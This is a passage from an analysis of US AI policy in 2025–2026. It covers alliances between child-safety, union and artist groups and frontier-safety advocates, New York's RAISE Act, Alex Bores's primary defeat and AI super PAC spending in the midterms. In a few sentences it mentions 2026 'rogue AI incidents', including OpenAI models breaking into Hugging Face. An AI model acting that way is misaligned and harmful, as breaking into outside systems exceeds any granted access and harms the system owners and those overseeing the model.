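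By December 2026 Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption as part of a federal AI framework (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the ban proposed in 2025, and Trahan now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place. The bill would mainly affect state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not protections for minors, so child-safety groups would have less reason to help the catastrophic-risk groups oppose it.

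## Alliances with unions, parents and artists

Child-safety groups, musicians and unions opposed the federal ban on state AI laws mainly because it threatened state laws on their own issues. Their campaigns have produced rules on children's chatbots and performers' voices, often passed by near-unanimous votes, but those rules do not address catastrophic risk. The alliances have so far brought catastrophic-risk advocates more public support than legislation. By December 2026, the president of a union with 1.8 million members was calling for a pause on dangerous frontier AI.

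### Parents and companion chatbots

Parents' groups want companies to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, discussing sex with minors or taking the place of friends. Their strongest asset is testimony, because legislators are more reluctant to argue with a bereaved parent than to dispute a forecast about superintelligence. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued the company and spoke in favor of a California bill, SB 243.

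SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which simulate a human relationship. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. The bill passed the Senate 33–3 and the Assembly 59–1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025.

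That month Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it could amount to a total ban. Like the sponsors of SB 1047, the parents' groups lost the provision that might have kept a product off the market.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they aren't human. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. But the committee also narrowed the bill, Roll Call reports. Age checks would no longer apply to general-purpose chatbots,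 only to companion ones. The committee also softened a provision that would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely risked having sexual conversations with minors.

Even legislation on children's online safety stalled between the two chambers. The House overwhelmingly passed its own package in June, as PYMNTS reported in *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. By mid-November supporters hoped to attach a bill on child sexual exploitation to the annual defense bill, as Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. A separate bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes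 sue had passed the Senate in January, but the House had not taken it up.

Congress has passed one notable law of this kind, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove sexual images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The House approved it 409–2.

State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), which argues that bans and age checks copied from social media laws would work badly. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word the state rules so that they exempt some key products. A parent's testimony can make legislators want a chatbot law, but it gives them little help in deciding which products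 count as companions. Those definitions get much less public attention, so company lawyers have more influence over them.

Parents have also had help from state attorneys general, who can sue under existing consumer-protection laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and eight states sued OpenAI that October over harm to minors. Catastrophic-risk advocates can't easily copy this, because the harm they fear most hasn't happened. State lawyers could still learn from the suits how AI companies work, which would help in California, where the attorney general also enforces SB 53.

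### Unions and automation

Unions want a say in how employers use AI, limits on surveillance and automated firing, and protection for jobs. Besides members and lobbyists, they have the power to strike. In 2023, Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and its actors for 118. The actors' new contract required studios to get performers' consent and pay them for many uses of their digital copies. A strike can produce an enforceable rule without legislation, but the rule covers only the employers who sign the contract, so a strike by actors can't force an AI developer such as OpenAI to test a model.

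Unions have had less success with automation laws. In 2023 the Teamsters backed a California bill, AB 316, to require a trained human operator in driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. It passed the Assembly 69–4 and the Senate 36–2, but Newsom vetoed it, saying state regulators already had enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024, and in 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers.

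Unions and catastrophic-risk advocates both distrust voluntary promises and want states to keep their power to regulate. But they can disagree about what makes AI acceptable. For example, a driverless truck that never crashes and always obeys its owner would satisfy most safety researchers but would still put a Teamster out of work.

The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) contains a letter to Congress from spring 2026. The signers included the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, along with Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and, later, the Future of Life Institute. They asked Congress to protect workers' rights and livelihoods but made no request about catastrophic risk. The safety groups did get one thing they wanted, a statement that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", which would also leave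 room for state laws like SB 53.

The American Federation of Teachers has moved furthest toward the advocates' cause. In July 2025 it announced a teacher-training program with $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million in money and technical help from OpenAI, and $500,000 from Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026 it wanted to restrict AI in classrooms and tax big technology companies (Sparks, 2026).

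On December 1 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until enforceable and independently verified safeguards exist. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) also called for a ban on AI systems independently improving their own capabilities. These demands go well beyond SB 53.

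Weingarten cited warnings from people inside AI companies, so the researchers' statements of that year seem to have reached at least one powerful ally. The union's other concerns about AI include students' privacy and the damage a collapse in AI investment could do to its members' pensions. It is not yet clear how much of its lobbying the union will devote to a pause when schools have more immediate needs.

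### Artists and their voices

Artists want control over digital copies of themselves and payment when companies train AI on their work. They bring fame and, in music, the support of rich record companies. Both helped pass Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the House approved 93–0 and the Senate 30–0. Governor Bill Lee signed it in March 2024 at a Nashville music venue, with the country singer Luke Bryan present.

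The act added voices to the state's existing protection of people's names and likenesses. It also allows lawsuits against companies that distribute tools whose main purpose is to imitate someone without permission. A model like ChatGPT has many other purposes, so the law places little burden on frontier AI companies. In June 2026 a US Senate committee advanced a bill that would make platforms remove unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

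Payment for training data would cost the companies far more, and Congress has not required it. But Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* cites a 2024 poll in which nearly three in four people said AI companies should have to compensate creators.

### Why some subjects do better

| Subject | Bill | Final votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's chatbots | California SB 243 | Senate 33–3, Assembly 59–1 | Signed, 2025 |
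| Driverless trucks | California AB 316 | Senate 36–2, Assembly 69–4 | Vetoed, 2023 |
| Voices and likenesses | Tennessee ELVIS Act | Senate 30–0, House 93–0 | Signed, 2024 |
| Frontier AI | California SB 1047 | Senate 30–9, Assembly 48–16 | Vetoed, 2024 |
| Frontier AI | California SB 53 | Senate 29–8, Assembly 59 in favor | Signed, 2025 |

Only the two frontier AI bills had any provision on catastrophic risk.

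Popularity doesn't explain much of this pattern. In a March 2026 poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 73% of likely voters wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Legislators have acted on only the first of these demands, though support for the two was similar.

The cost to industry seems to matter more. SB 243, the ELVIS Act and SB 53 all left the companies' main products on the market. The truck bill would have removed much of the reason for building driverless trucks, and Newsom vetoed it even though it had passed by huge majorities. Five bills are too few to prove this, and four of them went to the same governor, but they suggest that allies improve a bill's chances most when companies can afford to comply. Leading the Future also says it supports protecting children online, so the industry could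 easily offer child-safety rules in return for preempting state laws on frontier AI.

### Joint declarations and the Guardrails Alliance

The Pro-Human Declaration is the most ambitious attempt to combine the movements' demands. Its 33 principles include a ban on superintelligence in almost the same words as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter. They also include criminal penalties for some executives and testing chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts. The teachers' union AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the group Parents RISE! signed the declaration, as did Megan Garcia, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon.

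The signers agreed on so much partly because they left out the disputes with the most money at stake. The declaration says the benefits of AI should be "shared broadly", but doesn't say which jobs to protect or whether artists should be paid for training data. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some of the liability provisions would need more detail before becoming policy.

In September the coalition held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders were on the program, according to Javaid (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*. Curi (2026) reported in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a week earlier, was also on the program. Weingarten spoke there too.

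The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that launched in June 2026, asks its supporters for money as well as signatures. It began with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Gage identifies the unions as the AFT and the American Association of University Professors. Its donors also include safety researchers at OpenAI, one of whom feared that four years of research would be wasted unless it led to binding rules.

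These supporters have different reasons for giving, but they all fund a campaign against candidates who have the AI industry's financial backing. In October the group announced $1.2 million in spending against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

Opposing candidates because of who backs them can hurt politicians who are useful to another part of the coalition. The group also opposed Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican. In July, Husted and Andy Kim, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to require parental safeguards on companion chatbots and prohibit the chatbots from encouraging self-harm, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A parents' group that needs Republican votes might have preferred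 to keep him as a sponsor. But if the threat of opposition makes other candidates less willing to take industry money, it could help every part of the coalition.

### The data center moratorium bill

Supporters of these alliances argue that legislators won't confront the AI industry over an abstract risk unless larger groups push them to. Critics reply that those groups' demands displace frontier safety rules, or tie the safety movement to bad proposals. One test of these arguments is a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in early 2026 to stop construction of new AI data centers until federal safeguards are in place. It appeals to people worried about electricity bills and jobs as well as to people who want to slow AI development.

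Leicht considers the bill an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea. He writes that safety advocates helped interest the two legislators in AI risk, though he thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would probably have turned against AI anyway. In his account, even the bill's would-be supporters have fallen back on defending it as a way to "send a message".

The bill is a crude way to reduce catastrophic risk. Halting data center construction would limit the growth of computing power and so might slow the training of larger models. But companies could keep using their existing data centers, and the halt alone wouldn't require anyone to test a model or secure it against theft. The best argument for the bill is that companies might accept safety rules so that construction could resume. That works only if they think the bill could pass, and Leicht puts its chances at basically nil.

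For the same reason, the bill probably didn't displace a better one. Congress wasn't close to passing a strong frontier safety law, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez caucused with the minority party. The bill harms the advocates mainly by damaging their reputation, since opponents can describe a modest disclosure bill as a first step toward stopping construction. Leicht accepts that people who see a very high chance of disaster may reasonably take that risk.

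Sanders's later position weakens the objection somewhat, because the pause bill he promised in September is much closer to what some catastrophic-risk advocates want. Leicht, though, thinks a popular movement for a pause is bound to fail. Work on children's safety doesn't seem to have crowded out other AI legislation either. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation a week after Coxon's resignation.

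The displacement objection applies more strongly to the unions' letter. Three groups that work on catastrophic risk signed this detailed appeal to Congress, which never mentioned that risk. If a coalition tells members of Congress mainly about the priorities of its largest organizations, they can satisfy the coalition without regulating frontier models.

### The older charge of distraction

In 2023 critics complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied to the pause letter within days. They argued that its signers focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the growing power of a few companies. Many of the unions' and artists' demands come from this tradition of criticism.

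Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the legislative record both count against the charge that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. The ELVIS Act, SB 243 and the federal Take It Down Act, which deals entirely with a present harm, all became law after the extinction warnings of 2023. Some critics have since joined the coalition. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, argued in 2023 that the real danger was the corporations controlling AI. In 2026 she signed the Pro-Human Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence.

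## New York's RAISE Act and the defeat of its author

Some of the parents who campaigned for chatbot rules also asked for a law on frontier AI. In a December 2025 letter posted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group of New York parents, some of whom had lost children, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as the legislature had passed it. Hochul signed it a week later, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with language from SB 53, California's weaker law. In June 2026 the bill's author, Alex Bores, lost a primary for Congress after a super PAC network funded by AI investors spent $8.2 million against him. The industry probably gained more from the rewriting of the bill than from Bores's defeat, though the defeat attracted far more attention.

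### What the legislature passed

Bores, a former computer engineer, represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the State Assembly. He introduced the bill in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. An early version would have required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers, but the sponsors dropped both provisions before the legislature passed the bill on June 12.

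As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Before releasing a model, a developer had to publish a safety plan, put appropriate safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by conduct of an AI model, largely without human involvement, that would be a crime if a person did it.

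Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) called its passage a win for a safety movement that had been losing ground. After lobbying the legislature without success, industry groups turned to Governor Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The trade association NetChoice asked her for a veto five days after the vote. Its letter, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), objected to a patchwork of state rules and to putting liability on developers. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

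Opposition also came from the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities. It spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). The group argued that the bill would hold back open-source development and that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. The second point is reasonable, but the final law kept the computing threshold. It also replaced the $100 million spending test with a revenue test, which is an even worse guide to what a model can do.

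### How Hochul replaced the text

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. This gives the governor more power than a veto alone would, because legislators who want a signature have to negotiate over the wording. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with nearly verbatim text from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

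Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint had some merit, since the bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards. But Hochul could have asked for definitions instead of removing the duties.

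Political pressure is another possible explanation. The week news of the rewrite came out, six months before the primary, the super PAC Leading the Future launched an advertisement attacking Bores and the RAISE Act. In *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky quotes one anonymous person who had seen Hochul's changes and thought the super PAC had probably "scared her". This was a guess, and Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul. President Trump was about to sign his order against state AI laws, and matching California's law let New York answer complaints about a patchwork of state laws. Hochul went further than New York City's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, which had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

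Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the promised amendments on March 27, 2026. The table compares the June text with its replacement, which the New York State Senate (2026) published.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
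| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, plus some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | The company describes in detail how it handles risks, and must follow its plan |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
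| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some events that only show increased risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger to life, but for a narrower set of events |
| Risks from internal use | Release ban also covers use inside the company, except for training and testing | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million; courts can also order a company to comply | $1 million, then $3 million |
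| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The dropped provision on smaller models was aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a more powerful one. It was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul's office had "just let China off the hook". This is awkward for opponents who had said the bill would help China.

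### What the sponsors won back

Legislators improved on Hochul's first offer. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they restored the 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days) and added a requirement that safety plans be detailed. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

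The shorter deadline matters less than it seems because New York copied California's narrow definition of a reportable incident. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which fell below California's threshold, probably wouldn't have met New York's either. The June text gave a much stronger basis for requiring a report, since it covered critical failures of controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm. It would also have taken effect in March 2026, but the amendments delayed the law until January 1, 2027.

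The new office may turn out to be the more important gain. It can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. Large developers must pay its costs, and they must tell it who owns them before they can operate in the state.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they supported the law when Hochul signed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They already had to follow similar rules in California, so most of New York's would require little more of them.

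### The money in the Manhattan primary

Bores was by then running for Congress in New York's 12th district, which covers Manhattan from about 14th Street to 110th Street. The district is solidly Democratic, so the party's primary on June 23, 2026 effectively decided who would succeed the retiring representative, Jerrold Nadler. Micah Lasher, an assemblyman from the West Side, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, took 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and the lawyer George Conway 6%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

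Reports of AI spending on the race range from $8.2 million to $27 million because they count different groups. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, reports that the networks of Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, spent a combined $21.3 million. The difference, $13.1 million spent for Bores, matches the roughly $13 million that NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* attributes to Public First.

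*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest total, with $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him. The extra $6 million or so must have come mostly from outside the two networks. Part of it came from a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, who pledged $3.5 million the week before the vote. Describing the whole $27 million as spending by two AI companies is therefore misleading.

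These figures exclude the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg put toward supporting Lasher. Adding it to Leading the Future's spending brings the outside money spent against Bores to about $18 million, nearly the same as the amount spent for him.

### Why Bores lost

Nobody has measured whether Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores decided the race. Lasher led by only about four percentage points, so they would have decided it if they had moved two voters in every hundred from Bores to Lasher. The simplest interpretation is that the industry punished a legislator for regulating it, but the attack probably also brought Bores far more help. Pro-safety groups spent more than twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, and they might have spent much less if he had not been its main target.

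Local politics is a more convincing explanation for Bores's defeat. Nadler had chosen Lasher, who had once worked for him. Hochul, another former employer, also endorsed Lasher, as did the city comptroller, Mark Levine. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whose support might have helped a challenger, endorsed nobody. Bores had also worked for Palantir, a data company with federal immigration contracts. He said he had quit over its immigration work, but the connection was unhelpful in a Democratic primary. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win, although an Emerson College poll in May had found the two men about level.

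Voters also had little reason to choose between them on AI policy. The Assembly bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), lists Bores's name first and Lasher's second. Lasher also supported a moratorium on new data centers. Someone who wanted AI regulation could vote for Lasher because of Nadler's endorsement and give up very little, so the result is poor evidence of what the district thought about AI.

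Some of Bores's allies argue that the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attack did make him nationally known. But candidates often gain support as voters start paying attention, and $19 million in favorable spending would have helped almost anyone, so the backlash can't explain his whole rise.

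Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the AI companies that had taken an interest in the race, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act before the race began, so the attack didn't create his support for regulation.

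Lasher may vote the same way as Bores would have, but the advocates still lost a candidate who had made AI the center of his career and would probably have spent more time drafting bills and persuading colleagues. Few of the many members of Congress who say they support AI rules make them their main work. Adam Kovacevich, the technology industry lobbyist, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

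### Whether other legislators took fright

Bores warned before the vote that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Kovacevich also saw the spending as partly a signal to other politicians. Its effect wouldn't depend entirely on Bores losing, since most legislators would rather avoid an $8 million attack, even one they expected to survive.

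The legislators who spoke publicly were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and had criticized AI super PACs in his campaign. He won his state Senate race on the same day that Bores lost, and said that the issues and his focus would not change. In May, after months of advertisements against Bores, Gounardes had introduced a bill requiring the new state office to set minimum standards for companies' safety plans. According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), the standards would have to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The bill would restore part of what Hochul had removed, but the site lists no action since it went to committee on May 15.

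Members of Congress proposed more AI restrictions after the primary than before it, including the kill-switch bill and the pause bill that Bernie Sanders promised. By October, Leading the Future was itself spending $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the kill-switch bill. If these members feared the super PAC, it didn't stop them, but some might have been more cautious without that summer's hacking incidents.

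The threat was also expensive to carry out. By mid-October, the campaign against Bores accounted for 29% of Leading the Future's spending. The group had a little over $20 million left, enough for only two more campaigns of that size. A threat can still work when each legislator fears being one of the few targets, but legislators had also seen a rival network spend $13 million defending a target. Sledge argues that the New York race pushed the industry out of public view. Only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending in the midterms went to contested general election races.

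These examples can't settle whether legislators were deterred, because those who decide to leave AI alone seldom announce it. A frightened sponsor might never introduce a bill, or might remove the release ban before anyone else sees the draft. The strongest suspicion falls on Hochul, who cut the ban from the RAISE Act six months before the primary. If the advertisement influenced that decision, Leading the Future got most of what it could have hoped for before spending the bulk of its $8.2 million.

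## The 2026 midterm elections

Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores may have frightened some legislators in the spring, but by November 2026 they had less reason to fear the network. Its candidates lost close races in the general election, and super PACs classed as pro-safety outspent pro-industry ones. Voters in dozens of towns also restricted data centers. But Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day, and that wave probably explains more of the results than AI money does. Very little of the voting concerned catastrophic risk.

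### How much each side spent

According to Gage, pro-industry AI super PACs had spent $27.9 million on federal races by November 6, and pro-safety super PACs had spent $44.4 million. These are independent expenditures, and committees must report large ones within a day or two when an election is near. The fuller reports due on December 3 should therefore add more information about late donors than about total spending.

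Much of the safety side's lead came from the New York primary, where Bores's supporters spent about $19 million and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million. Without that race, the totals would be roughly $25 million for the safety side and $20 million for its opponents.

Other sources give larger totals. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives $250 million, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites $79 million from White's own tracker.

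| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides | Gage |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI developers, executives and investors | Campaign Legal Center |

About $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, which wanted friendlier rules for their own industry. The remaining $80 million is close to the tracker's figure for AI. The $79 million and $72.3 million figures probably differ because the trackers include different groups.

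*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the election, reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losers, but crypto groups spent $64 million of that on the Ohio Senate race alone.

The $180 million is the total donated, and a good deal of it was not spent on candidates. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, and Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending it on elections. But with $40 million for its other work, the group can put more of its remaining donations into campaigns.

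### Leading the Future's record

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. By Gage's count, it backed candidates in three competitive races and lost all three. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, with reports ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary campaign in North Carolina.

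Gage's count of three leaves out Florida's 25th district, where Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First. Gage lists that seat separately from the network's safe ones. Including it would make the record one win in four.

The network calls 2026 the start of a "multi-cycle effort" and says it is looking to 2028. Hashim and colleagues report that industry-backed groups had also argued before the election that AI would sway too few votes to matter and that safety groups were trying to take credit for other people's victories. If AI did sway too few votes to matter, the network's losses are poor evidence that its policies are unpopular.

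Industry super PACs can also cite high overall win rates. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can raise its win rate by spreading small sums among near-certain winners. The money may still be useful to the industry, since members from safe seats also vote on AI bills and may be grateful for the help.

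### The "11 for 11" record

The most impressive record belonged to two groups that campaigned mainly against candidates. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of the Guardrails Alliance's targets in the general election. Gage reports this as "11 for 11". But both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record covers ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans.

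Suppose each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any help from these groups. If the races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose is

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. If each had a 90% chance of losing, it would be 39%. The 80% is only an assumption, but these were mostly Republicans whose seats Democrats were already trying to win.

The races weren't independent either, because a national swing affects all of them at once. If the swing was equally likely to be large, giving each Republican a 95% chance of losing, or moderate, giving each a 65% chance, the average would still be 80%, but all nine would lose about a third of the time. The groups may have helped to defeat some of these candidates, but nine losses in nine races aren't strong evidence that they did.

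Jimmy Gomez, the tenth target, was a Democrat in a heavily Democratic part of Los Angeles, so a wave against Republicans can't explain his defeat. His race was still too close to call the next morning, so even a small effect from the Guardrails Alliance's campaign could have decided it. But many things can affect a single local race, and nobody has isolated the effect of the group's spending.

### Donors who backed away

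Leading the Future's bad reputation had already cost it money before the general election. It had announced that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give $50 million in two equal parts. In February 2026 the network still expected the second $25 million by the end of March, but the money didn't come, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

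OpenAI employees had criticized the gifts as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had given in a personal capacity, but this did little to calm them. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a forthcoming blog post on the subject. In the published version, the company said that no outside political group spoke for it.

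Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible about how the super PAC reflected on the company, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. The public learned of Brockman's decision only at the end of September.

Hashim and Irwin blame Leading the Future's troubles mainly on its failure to foresee the rogue AI incidents of 2026 and the backlash to them. But the protest inside OpenAI is a much better explanation for why Brockman stopped giving. The incidents can't be the reason, because he wrote to staff in June and OpenAI's models didn't break into Hugging Face until July.

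Ron Conway's reversal is weaker evidence that concern about AI safety drove donors away. Conway, a technology investor who mostly supports Democrats, was one of the network's early backers, but in October a spokesman, Jay Carney, said Conway regretted ever giving it money. *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies* (Gerut, 2024) reports that Conway had already left Fairshake in 2024 after it announced support for the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake of taking money from supporters of both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan spending. Conway may therefore have objected more to helping Republicans than to the network's position on AI.

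Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September. It still had more than $20 million left after the close races, so it can't have lost them for lack of money. Perhaps it was saving for 2028 because it had seen that new donors were hard to find. It may also have doubted that spending more would help.

Its opponents had worked to create that doubt. The Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". In *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT, which organized a ChatGPT boycott, says it gathered more than 50 groups behind a pledge to reject Leading the Future. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that more than 100 Democratic campaign workers made a similar appeal to their party's leaders, and describes association with the network as "almost poisonous" for candidates.

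A super PAC can advertise without a candidate's permission, so candidates who take such a pledge can do little more than disown its help. They may want to disown it because an opponent can respond to any advertisement by attacking whoever paid for it. That risk makes even a large amount of money less useful.

The tactic also threatens Public First, which depends heavily on people who work at Anthropic. Voters who learn to distrust AI money may not distinguish companies that want regulation from those that don't. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, and he didn't limit the remark to one side.

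### Opinion, the wave or the safety groups' money

Hashim and Irwin concluded in October that voters wanted AI regulation so much that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". Many candidates seemed to agree. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The suggested messages that House Democrats' campaign committee published for outside groups mentioned AI or data centers in almost half of the key races. Some Republicans made similar attacks, and a super PAC backed by Trump criticized Democrats for their links to data centers.

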